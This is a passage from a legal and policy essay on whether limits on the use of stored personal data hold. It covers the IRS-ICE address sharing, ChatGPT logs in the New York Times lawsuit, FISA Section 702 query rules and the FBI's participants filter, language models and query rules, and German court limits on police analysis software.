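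The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS gave addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under a 2025 data-sharing agreement. ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS compared ICE's file with its own records by computer and sent back 47,289 addresses, all to a single ICE employee. For 42,695 of them, it had checked only that the name and taxpayer number matched and that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postcode. Some entries in that field read "Unknown Address".

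Taxpayers' groups, unions and immigrant organisations sued, and most of these details emerged in court. In February 2026 the IRS admitted that it had disclosed addresses on the basis of incomplete requests, though it estimated these made up less than 5% of the total. Fortune (2026) reported a judge's finding that the agency had broken the law about 42,695 times.

In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington found the written agreement probably lawful, because section 6103 allows the IRS to give an address to a qualifying investigator and the court saw nothing in the text that forbids doing so on a large scale. But on 8 September it upheld an injunction against the way the IRS had carried the agreement out. The procedure did not require ICE to supply any address and did not restrict the data to people working on the case. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that it "automates the review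 of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). She called the government's complaint that the injunction hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court."

ICE already had the addresses when a judge first stopped the transfers in November 2025. In February 2026, a court in Massachusetts therefore ordered ICE not to view, copy or act on them. The government appealed, and the appeals court in Boston scheduled the argument for 7 October.

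The legal scholar Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the Privacy Act urgently needs expanded coverage and independent oversight. The tax case offers some support for both. The Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it does not cover many of the people ICE was looking for. An independent reviewer with access to ICE's file could have noticed the "Unknown Address" entries before the IRS replied. Oversight would be less useful against the February ruling, which rests on the wording of section 6103 that only Congress can change.

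### ChatGPT conversations in a copyright lawsuit

OpenAI stores ChatGPT conversations so that users can return to them, and in some cases uses them to improve its models. It tells users that it will erase deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons.

That exception became important in 2025, when a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to stop erasing consumer chats. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over the use of its articles in training, and wanted to find out whether ChatGPT reproduced them for users. OpenAI announced the order to users in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), and later told them that it had ended on 26 September, though the company still had to hold some data from April to September of that year. The court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version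 for large organisations. The order also did not affect business customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to store their chats, because there was nothing to preserve.

The *Times* and other publishers also asked to see conversations. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then settled for 20 million chosen at random from those between December 2022 and November 2024. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names and numbers does not make a chat about someone's finances or immigration status any less private, and that the users had no chance to object. It offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were directly relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

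Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She considered the other chats relevant because they could help show whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists the three safeguards she relied on: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order governing what the parties may do with the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. In March, Wang added 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

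The parties argued about all of this in open court, so no historian or regulator had to uncover it. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the publishers asked for sanctions in July, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence that included ChatGPT logs. In November, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the case was still awaiting a decision on whether it needed a trial.

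Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who argued that a company that cared about privacy would not collect and keep so much data. He has a point, since the 20 million chats predate the preservation order and OpenAI must therefore have kept them in the normal course of business. But the order also shows that a limit on retention can be overridden as easily as a limit on use. Users who deleted their chats in the summer of 2025 had done everything they could, and OpenAI still had to keep the chats. The order did not affect enterprise customers, whom the court exempted, or customers whose chats OpenAI had never stored.

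### How the limits failed

| Case | Limit | Type of failure | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Confidentiality law of 1929 | Congress changed the law to release names; the rule never covered block counts | More than 50 years for the counts, 64 for the names |
| Street View | A general law on intercepting radio signals | Accidental capture, by Google's account | About three years |
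| TraceTogether | A minister's assurance | A broad exception, in the form of a general police power | Seven months after the assurance |
| Tax records | Section 6103 | The government read an exception broadly, and the IRS broke its conditions | About half a year for the incomplete requests |
| ChatGPT logs | A promise to delete within 30 days | A broad exception, for legal duties | Almost none |

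The tax case is the only one in which courts found that someone had probably broken a use rule. This complicates Hoofnagle's argument that such rules fail because nobody can monitor compliance. Better monitoring would have helped with Street View and the tax records, but not with the census names, the TraceTogether data or the chats, where the law allowed what happened.

People can at least read an exception before they hand over their data. Singapore's police power was already in the Code when Balakrishnan gave his assurance, and OpenAI's policy mentioned legal duties. A drafter who wants a use rule to hold therefore has to check outside the rule for any general police or court power that overrides it. No comparable check protects against a change in the law, as the census names show.

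### What five failures cannot show

All five cases are well known because something went wrong. They cannot show how often use limits fail, since nobody has counted the data stores whose holders kept their promises. They also do not show that acquisition rules work better. The Street View cars collected data that the project was not meant to collect, and a court suspended OpenAI's deletion schedule. The sample also omits undiscovered failures, searches by intelligence agencies, and data that governments buy.

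The census itself is probably the best example of a limit that has lasted. The wartime provision expired in 1947. Today the bureau may use people's answers only for statistics and may not show them to another agency, and an employee who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to give the bureau's address lists to local governments that wanted to challenge its population counts. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, did not override census confidentiality. No release of a named person's answers since 1947 has come to light.

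This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the 1943 disclosure stayed hidden for 64 years. The rule still permits counts for small areas. In 2004 it emerged that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by postcode.

Like the census law, Section 6103 carries criminal penalties, and the IRS, like the Census Bureau, depends on people trusting it with accurate information. But Section 6103 has an exception for criminal investigations, which the census law lacks, and ICE used that exception to ask for 1.28 million addresses.

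## Do rules on searching a store hold once the store exists?

Officials have counted searches of one large American intelligence store year by year, which makes it a better test of use rules than the census and tax records, where historians and judges had to piece together what happened. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008, lets US agencies collect foreigners' messages without a warrant for each person. They also pick up Americans' messages in the process. Appeals courts have upheld the collection, so those Americans are protected mainly by rules on who may search the store and for what purpose.

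### How an American's messages get into the store

Suppose the NSA believes that a shipping agent in Dubai is buying missile parts for a foreign government. It can read his email without asking a judge for permission, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the whole programme for up to a year and leaves the choice of targets to the agencies. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence apply once a year to the court, which works largely in secret. They describe the kinds of intelligence they want, currently about foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade, and submit procedures for choosing targets and for searching the results.

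The NSA then designates the shipping agent's email address, and his American email provider must hand over his messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies may not target Americans, a term that here includes permanent residents and US companies, or target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's mail. They follow these targeting rules closely. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) gives compliance rates of at least 99.8% from 2021 to 2024. The board, a federal watchdog, lacked a quorum to vote on the report, so the conclusions are its staff's.

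Suppose a woman in Ohio sells pump valves to the shipping agent and writes to him every week. The NSA collects her messages along with his. This is called incidental collection, and it breaks no rule, even though nobody suspects her of anything. The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects this way.

The agencies keep the raw messages for five years by default, or longer if a senior official certifies in writing that the messages serve an intelligence need. An analyst who mentions the Ohio woman in a report normally replaces her name with a label such as "USP1". The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) receives only the messages of targets who are relevant to its full national security investigations. In 2025 there were roughly 10,600 such targets, about 3% of the total.

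At this point an FBI agent might type the Ohio woman's name into the system. This is a query, which the procedures define as using "one or more terms to retrieve" the raw messages or data about them. The agent must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The Oversight Board's staff stress that a query brings in no new messages. But if the FBI had set out to read her email from the start, it would have needed a warrant or an individual FISA order, which is why critics call these "backdoor searches".

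### Misuse and reform

The FBI often broke the query rules. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group that wants a warrant requirement, lists examples in its briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026). They include baseless searches for the messages of protesters across the political spectrum, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, members of Congress, journalists and political commentators. The surveillance court called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread".

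The software's design caused much of the trouble. FBI agents often search several databases at once, and until the summer of 2021 the system included the Section 702 data unless they opted out, so many searched it without meaning to. A batch tool also let them run a long list of names or numbers under a single justification. The Justice Department found tens of thousands of improper queries from such batches between 2019 and 2021. That total is somewhat higher than the number of actual mistakes, because one bad term makes every query in a batch count as improper.

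In 2018, Congress began requiring the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches about Americans, if they were run for a criminal investigation unrelated to national security. By September 2023 the FBI had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases in which the law required it.

The FBI made agents opt in from 2021 and tightened several other rules. In April 2024 Congress wrote most of these changes into law and added some of its own, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act:

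- A supervisor or lawyer must approve each FBI query about an American before it runs, and the FBI's deputy director must approve those about political figures and the media.
- The agent must first write down the facts that justify the search.
- The Justice Department must audit every such query within 180 days.
- Agents may not search solely for evidence of a crime, except to deal with a threat to life or to meet duties to preserve or disclose evidence in litigation.

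A proposal to require a warrant fell one vote short in the House of Representatives.

### What the query counts measure

| Year | FBI queries about Americans | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Every search of systems that included Section 702 data |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Different search terms, so repeats drop out |
| 2023 | 57,094 | As in 2022 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | As in 2022 |
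| 2025 | 7,413 | As in 2022 |

The first two rows are not comparable because they use different counting methods. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for a warrant requirement, puts the 2022 total at about 200,000 under the old method. Even the drop from 3.4 million to 200,000 exaggerates the change in behaviour, because nearly all of the 3.2 million queries in the first half of 2021 came from a few huge batches that one user ran to find possible American victims of Russian hacking. The FBI ran 223,041 queries in the second half of 2021, and the rate in 2022 was a little under half of that.

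The figures from 2022 to 2025 use one method and show a 94% fall, which is far too large to dismiss as an effect of counting. The surveillance court said in 2024 that the decline alone made the FBI's practices less intrusive than they were two or three years earlier.

The rise in 2025 is harder to interpret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) called it slight, but it was about a third. Queries about politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organisations rose from 227 to 839. Queries solely for evidence of a crime rose from 114 to 1,081, though the later figure may include repeats. The FBI attributes some of the growth to its duties to disclose evidence in litigation, which the 2024 law allows as an exception. The FBI's decline was not matched at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which together reported 7,724 search terms about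 Americans in 2025, up from 4,684 in 2022.

### The government's case

The government can also point to better compliance. In the first year under the 2024 law, auditors found that 98.66% of the FBI's queries about Americans followed all the rules. In October 2025 the Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be engaging in the "widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier. The surveillance court had reached a similar but more cautious view that March. Earlier compliance rates are only roughly comparable, because auditors then sampled field offices, but the newer audits are more thorough.

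Officials often defend the programme by citing its value to the president. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, his daily intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information from the NSA. That supports collecting foreigners' messages, but it is little evidence for searching them for Americans. The Oversight Board's staff say that queries about Americans helped avert threats to life and critical infrastructure, but the public version of their report contains few details that would let an outsider judge that claim.

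The staff also worry that the rules now deter useful searches. Agents told the Inspector General about "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline for honest mistakes. The Justice Department has heard that some agents read through the raw messages by hand to avoid running a query. This evidence is anecdotal, but if it is right, the query count falls even though agents are still reading the messages.

### The filter that nobody counted

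In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers reviewing an FBI field office noticed a feature of one of the bureau's main FISA systems that officials have called the "advanced filter function" or the participants filter. After searching for the shipping agent, an FBI agent could open a menu of everyone who had been in contact with him, see how often each person appeared, and pick out the Ohio woman's messages.

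The FBI treated filtering by participant as sorting the results of a search it had already made. The system did not require the agent to give a justification or get a supervisor's approval, and it kept no record that would let anyone audit the choice. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that each use of the filter was a new query, because choosing a participant made that person's account a search term. The FBI switched the filter off that month and restored it later in 2025 in a version that requires the usual approvals and logs each use.

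The FBI had some reason for its original reading. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the filter as a way for agents to narrow a query they had already run. The Oversight Board's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal because, except in rare cases, the filter showed only messages that the first search had already returned. The Justice Department thought most of the filtered searches would have met the query standard. It found no sign that agents had used the filter for improper searches about Americans, but it had no historical data to check.

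However, the staff's argument about risk would apply to almost any query, because every query returns a subset of messages that the government already holds. If narrowing down lawfully collected messages were harmless, there would be little need for query rules. The agent's reason for looking at the shipping agent does not justify singling out a woman who sells him valves. The agent could in principle have found her messages by reading the whole result, but that might take days, and the time it takes is part of what protects people whose messages are in a large store.

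The filter also weakens the evidence from the counts. Just Security concludes that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown, but the system had included the filter since 2014, so all the figures in the table may leave out searches. If agents used the filter about equally often each year, the decline is still real. But from 2021 an ordinary query required more and more paperwork while the filter required none, so some agents may have switched to the filter. The 98.66% compliance rate has the same weakness, because auditors could check only the queries that the FBI had identified as queries.

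A second episode suggests that the first was not isolated. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed its approval of the programme, but the judge objected to tools that let analysts process the raw messages, according to a New York Times report quoted by The American Prospect (2026). The opinion is classified, but the Brennan Center, relying on press accounts, says that the FBI had been using another, similar filter without following the 2024 rules, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also relaying the Times, reported that the ruling bars agencies from using such filters to examine the messages of particular people in contact with foreigners. If these accounts are accurate, the 2025 counts are incomplete for all three agencies.

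Unlike the companies Hoofnagle described, the FBI kept logs and had lawyers and outside auditors to read them. The rules still missed a class of searches for about a decade, because the software's definition of a query was narrower than the law's.

### Does a search need its own warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant to read someone's private messages. Three federal appeals courts have held that the government needs no warrant to collect Americans' messages incidentally under Section 702. Those rulings are about acquisition, and for searches of the stored messages the government relies mainly on the surveillance court, which must check that the query procedures satisfy the Fourth Amendment and has repeatedly approved them without requiring a warrant.

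The main challenge comes from the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a New York resident who pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the collection of his messages with foreign targets. But it held that a query about an American is a separate Fourth Amendment event that must itself be reasonable, and sent the case back to a lower court. In a decision made public in January 2025, that court ruled that the FBI's searches were unconstitutional because the agents had neither a warrant nor a valid exception. It still let the evidence stand because it found that the agents had acted in good faith.

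Ordinary policing offers a parallel. Since *Riley v. California* (2014), officers who lawfully take a phone from someone they arrest have generally needed a warrant to search it. Courts in Germany and elsewhere in Europe have considered similar questions about data that a state already holds. However, the 2025 ruling came from a single trial court and does not bind other judges, and the surveillance court continues to approve warrantless queries.

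Hasbajrami was also unusual in being able to challenge the searches, because the government had prosecuted him and told him about the surveillance. Someone like the Ohio woman would probably never learn that an agent had searched for her, so she could not challenge the search in court.

The practical objection to warrants used to be that hundreds of thousands of applications would overwhelm the judges. Just Security replies that the FBI cannot celebrate a few thousand queries and also call a warrant unworkable. Most proposals would let an agent check whether a person appears in the store without a warrant, and require one only to read the messages. By the government's statistics, this would eliminate 62% to 98% of applications, which on the 2025 count would leave about 150 to 2,800 a year.

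A warrant requirement might also help with audit fatigue, since the worst outcome for an agent with a weak application would be the judge's refusal. Searches for information about victims are a harder problem, because a warrant normally requires probable cause, and the FBI has none against a company that foreign hackers are about to attack. The proposals include exceptions for security needs, and the rule's effectiveness would depend a good deal on how broadly agents interpreted them.

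### Is a language model's summary a query?

The rules on searching for Americans apply when somebody uses a search term that identifies an American. In Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (July 2026), Patel argues that analysts can get round these rules with large language models. A model matches on meaning, so an analyst can ask who is organising a protest and, without typing anyone's name, get the name of someone whose messages never contain the word "protest".

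Take the messages of the shipping agent and the Ohio woman again. On the wording of the procedures, different requests to a model seem to get different answers:

| Request | Is it a query? | Is it a query about an American? |
|---|---|---|
| "What did she write to him?", with her name | Yes | Yes |
| "Which Americans supply him?" | Probably, since the words serve as search terms | Probably not, since none of them identifies her |
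| "Summarise everything he received this month" | Unclear, since it resembles reading a target's mail | Probably not |
| A general task, during which the model itself searches for her address | Yes, if the model's own search terms count | Yes, and someone should approve it before it runs |

The Justice Department's reasoning about the filter helps with the last request, because the department treated an account as a search term even though nobody had typed it. That reasoning does not help much with the second and third requests, in which nobody selects the Ohio woman. The model reads everyone's messages and puts her name in its answer. As Patel writes, it can evade limits on specific Americans' information "by accessing all Americans' information."

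An analyst may already read the shipping agent's mail and come across the woman there, so a model that does this for one target does nothing new. But a model could also read everything that the FBI holds on 10,600 targets, which no team of people could do. The rules, like the filter, depended partly on how slowly people read.

The model's answer might be a better trigger than the question, and PCAST's "moment of particularization" would fall there. A system could withhold an American's name from the answer until a supervisor approved its release, and log the request and every message the model used. Intelligence reports already replace names with labels such as "USP1" in a similar way. But Patel warns that a model may work out from context who "USP1" is, without anyone having to file a request. The campaign group Restore the Fourth goes further in *why bother querying fisa databases when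 you can prompt instead*, calling for reform bills to cover each occasion when a model takes in an American's messages. That would close the gap, but an agency would need to know which messages were Americans' before the model read them.

Models could weaken the limit on retention too. An agency can keep messages past five years if an official signs a written justification. A model can draft thousands of these justifications, which would make the official's signature a much weaker check.

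The public does not know how much of this is already happening. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review article, describes how quickly commercial models spread through the defence and intelligence agencies after the Pentagon signed contracts with AI companies in 2025. Congress has not addressed the use of models on Section 702 data, and if the surveillance court has, its analysis is classified.

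### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, only partly because of the dispute over warrants. According to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026), a trade association's summary, Democrats refused to extend it while Bill Pulte was in line to become acting Director of National Intelligence, and President Trump wanted to link an extension to an election bill.

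Collection has continued despite the lapse of Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court approvals issued before the lapse stay in force until they expire, and that the surveillance court keeps its oversight until then. Providers must still hand over messages. The Brennan Center calculates that the current approval runs until 17 March 2027.

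By early December Congress had not renewed Section 702. The heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked it to do so in November, and some members hoped to attach an extension to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, explained the haste in an interview quoted in Baratta (2026), *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, saying that after January "it's going to be a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill and want a warrant requirement and an end to government purchases of Americans' data from brokers. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702.

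These deadlines have given Congress much of its power over the agencies. Congress added query rules in 2018 and again in 2024, each time in a law that extended the authority to collect. The agencies would have had less reason to accept those rules if the authority had been permanent.

If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a far stricter rule on acquisition. But in June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. The agencies already collect communications abroad in bulk under the older Executive Order 12333, without court supervision. Patel notes that when the FBI searches that data for Americans, it has no specific query rules,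 only a general requirement that its activities have a valid purpose and comply with the law.

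## Should analysing data already held count as a new intrusion?

The dispute over FBI queries is partly about whether searching stored messages is a legally separate event or merely the end of a lawful collection. Since the 1980s, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has treated the state's use of personal data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for as a new interference with a constitutional right. The interference is lawful only if a statute allows it and the new purpose is important enough. Because this limit on use has constitutional force, the German parliament cannot lift it by ordinary legislation, which is how the US Congress lifted census confidentiality in 1942.

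### The fresh-collection test

The court developed this approach in a case about a 1983 West German census law, which would have let officials use people's answers to correct local population registers and pass some of the data to other authorities. The court struck down these provisions that December. It derived from the constitution a right to informational self-determination, under which people may in principle decide for themselves who learns and uses facts about them. The judges reasoned that no item of data is trivial any more, because a computer can link any record to any other. This resembles the American view in the OECD debate that context and use make data sensitive, but the German judges concluded that a statute must fix the data's purpose before the state compels anyone to answer.

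The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) set out the details when it reviewed the surveillance powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). The police authority that collected the data may go on using it as a lead, without new grounds, if it does so for the same task and to protect the same interests. If the purpose is new, the court asks whether the constitution would let the authority collect the data again, by an equally intrusive method, for that purpose.

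Suppose the police tap the phone of a man they suspect of planning a bombing. In one call, his cousin mentions that he works a few evenings for cash while drawing unemployment benefit. In another, a friend talks about a murder that detectives elsewhere have failed to solve. The benefits office would want the first recording, and the detectives the second.

The benefits office is not allowed to have the recording, even though it already exists and would be easy to copy, because nobody could lawfully tap a phone to catch someone earning a little undeclared money. A murder is serious enough to justify a phone tap, so a statute can let the detectives use the second recording. They need less evidence than they would for a new tap, as long as the recording gives them a specific basis for further investigation. But if it came from a microphone hidden in the man's home, the police may reuse it only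 to avert a danger as concrete as a new bugging operation would require, and an old murder would not normally qualify.

The German test depends on how serious the new purpose is, whereas the compatibility rule in the US Privacy Act depends on how closely the new purpose is related to the original one. The German test's practical weakness is that the officials who want the recording usually apply the test themselves, and they can do so only if they know how the police obtained it. Every item therefore needs a label stating its origin.

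### What the police software did in Hesse

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program from the US company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The government cited as a reason the murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, which had exposed how badly information flowed between police systems.

*Automated data analysis*, the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 16 February 2023 on the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg, describes how the system automatically copied data from three police databases. These held criminal records, files on possible future investigations and a register of all the cases the police had handled. The system also drew on telephone records, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. Some of the telephone records came from radio cell queries, which list every phone that connected to a particular mast. Officers could add other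 sources on request, including material from social networks with a court order, but the system had no direct connection to the internet.

A woman who witnesses a car accident gives the police her name, address and phone number, which they enter in their case register. If her phone was also near a burglary, an analysis program can connect the two records. It could then link her to her relatives, her car and the people who share her address, and an officer might suspect her even though no one has accused her of anything.

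By the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 2,000 of these, they were trying to avert a danger. In the other 12,000, they were trying to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had arisen. The complaint concerned this precautionary power, so the judgment affected about six out of seven uses in Hesse. Hamburg had copied much of the law but never applied it.

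### Why the court treated analysis as a separate interference

The court accepted that the police had a legitimate aim, that the software could find things less intrusive methods would miss, and that detectives have always combined facts from different files. But it found that the software had to meet two sets of constitutional requirements. Purpose limitation, including the fresh-collection test, applied because the software used data for purposes other than the original ones. A second set applied because analysis can produce knowledge that was not in any of the files, such as a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships.

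Purpose limitation alone might not cover this second effect. According to the court, the principle dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking, so the amount of work they could do limited how much they could learn. Software removes that limit. The FBI's participants filter had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Under the German approach, the time the software saves is a reason to require more justification.

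In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court had already held that data mining makes the joint use of a database by police and intelligence services more intrusive. The 2023 judgment applies to ordinary police files, and under it, the fewer restrictions the law places on the software, the stronger the grounds the police need.

| What the law lets the software do | What the police need before using it |
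|---|---|
| Analyse almost any data by almost any method, so that it can build profiles or cast suspicion on uninvolved people | An identifiable danger to something especially important, such as life or the security of the state |
| Analyse limited data by limited methods, so that the interference is less serious | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable importance, or the aim of protecting something especially important |
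| Find only what officers could realistically have found by hand, more slowly | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts, not just general experience of crime. The police must be able to tell what kind of incident might happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and roughly who would be involved.

A legislature that wants to let the police act earlier has to restrict both the data and the methods in the statute itself. It must specify which databases the program may use. It can reduce the intrusion further by excluding biometric data, people who are not suspects, or data from intelligence agencies, by setting retention periods, or by requiring officers to add files by hand for each case. Data from bugged homes and hacked computers may not be used in precautionary analysis.

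The law must restrict the methods of analysis by excluding self-learning systems and limiting how many steps the program takes on its own. It can require officers to start from a search term based on known facts, and prohibit using the program to rate how dangerous a person is. The police must give written reasons in each case for including particular data. The authorities must publish the detailed rules because the people affected rarely learn of an analysis and so cannot challenge it in court.

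The limits on data are mostly acquisition rules for the analysis program, though the police already hold the data elsewhere. If the accident witness's details never enter the program, no officer can misuse the program to link her to a burglary. The limits on methods are use rules, which depend on what officers ask the program to do. The German court regards an open search as more intrusive than a search for a known suspect, because an open search may direct suspicion at people the police had no reason to examine. This is almost the reverse of the position under Section 702, where a search that names nobody may fall outside the rules on Americans.

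The court considered a check of a person's record less intrusive if the program compared millions of records in seconds and did nothing further with those that did not match. This answers part of the objection that an automated check harms nobody, but still requires some justification for the check.

### What the German governments did next

The court declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse keep using its provision until 30 September 2023 under temporary conditions. The police could carry out precautionary analysis only if they suspected that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. The conditions also excluded data from phone taps, informants and other intrusive methods.

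The judgment did not discourage other governments. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new state and federal legislation, with each government trying to write a version that would satisfy the court. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, an overview by the civil liberties group that organised the original complaints, covers several of them:

- Hesse amended its law in 2023. GFF filed a new complaint in 2024, arguing that the legislature had left essential rules to the police.
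- Bavaria ran its own version of Gotham, called VeRA, for at least a year without a legal basis, by GFF's account. It now has a law, which GFF challenged in July 2025.
- North Rhine-Westphalia rewrote its law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear GFF's complaint against it. The police there may still use Gotham.

The Hessian and Bavarian cases were still pending in autumn 2026. Baden-Württemberg also decided to adopt Palantir's software, and GFF announced that it would sue there too, according to heise online's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir*. Hesse may be moving away from the software, since n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) reports that its licence is due to expire in 2027.

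heise online's *Federal Council calls for rapid deployment for the police* reports that the federal government withdrew from a plan for a shared platform in May 2023, and that the Federal Council, which represents the states, later urged it to resume the work. In April 2026 federal ministries were consulting on draft laws that would allow automated analysis by the BKA, the Federal Police and criminal investigators. A parliamentary notice, Deutscher Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), still described the powers as "planned" on 20 October. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that the draft for criminal investigations sets low thresholds and does not require a judge's order. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, finds that the drafts for the two police forces leave open how people would be protected from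 discrimination or get effective help from a court.

In DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026), Michael Kolain of the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy calls the general pattern a "cat-and-mouse game" in which the government makes minimal changes after each ruling. The record on data analysis partly supports him. The court gave legislators a long list of ways to restrict the data, and Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have used so few. But North Rhine-Westphalia changed its law considerably while a complaint was pending, and police are easier to challenge when they must have a statute and written reasons.

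Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further than the Federal Constitutional Court. He argues that merging police files into a permanent pool is a serious interference before anyone runs an analysis, and that the current laws are unconstitutional because they set no retention periods or thresholds for the pool. The court has shown some sympathy for this kind of argument. In *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (October 2024), it struck down part of the BKA's power to keep personal data. If Botta is right, strict rules on queries could not make up for the lack of rules on what goes into the pool.

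### Big Brother Watch and the stages of surveillance

The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar idea to bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The case followed Snowden's disclosures about British intelligence, which was tapping internet cables and searching the traffic. The court divided the process into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and stores them for a short time.
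2. Computers apply selectors, such as an email address, to pick out some of them.
3. Analysts read what the computers have picked out.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them in reports and may share them with others.

Privacy rights apply at every stage, but the court held that the intrusion grows as the process goes on. The intrusion is slight if a computer discards a person's message at once and much greater if an analyst reads it. The court therefore required "end-to-end safeguards", with an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage, independent approval at the start and independent review afterwards.

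Britain failed in three respects. A government minister, not an independent body, had approved the interception, the applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for selectors linked to a particular person. Congress wrote a similar prior-approval requirement for FBI queries in 2024.

But the court accepted bulk interception itself, which illustrates a risk of any theory in which the intrusion grows over time. If the first stage counts as slight, a government can justify collecting nearly everything by promising to be careful later. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque warned in a separate opinion that the judgment had opened the gates to an electronic Big Brother in Europe. The British cases also show why the order of safeguards matters, since an agency that breaks a rule at stage three already has the messages it collected at stage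 one.

### Carpenter and Chatrie

American courts have mostly focused on the moment the government first obtains the data. For decades they also held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank or a phone operator. This third-party doctrine would let the police demand, without a warrant, most of what technology companies store.

The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had ordered phone companies to hand over records of which masts a suspect's phone had used. The court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, which generally requires a warrant. It left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search. People carry their phones almost everywhere, and the records let the police trace anyone's past movements, including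 those of people nobody suspected when the company made the records.

The US Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones in a certain area at a certain time. Google searched Location History, a service that recorded users' positions about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres.

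The police got the data from Google in three steps. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. The officers chose nine of them, and Google provided two hours of those nine users' movements, including places outside the area. The officers then chose three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

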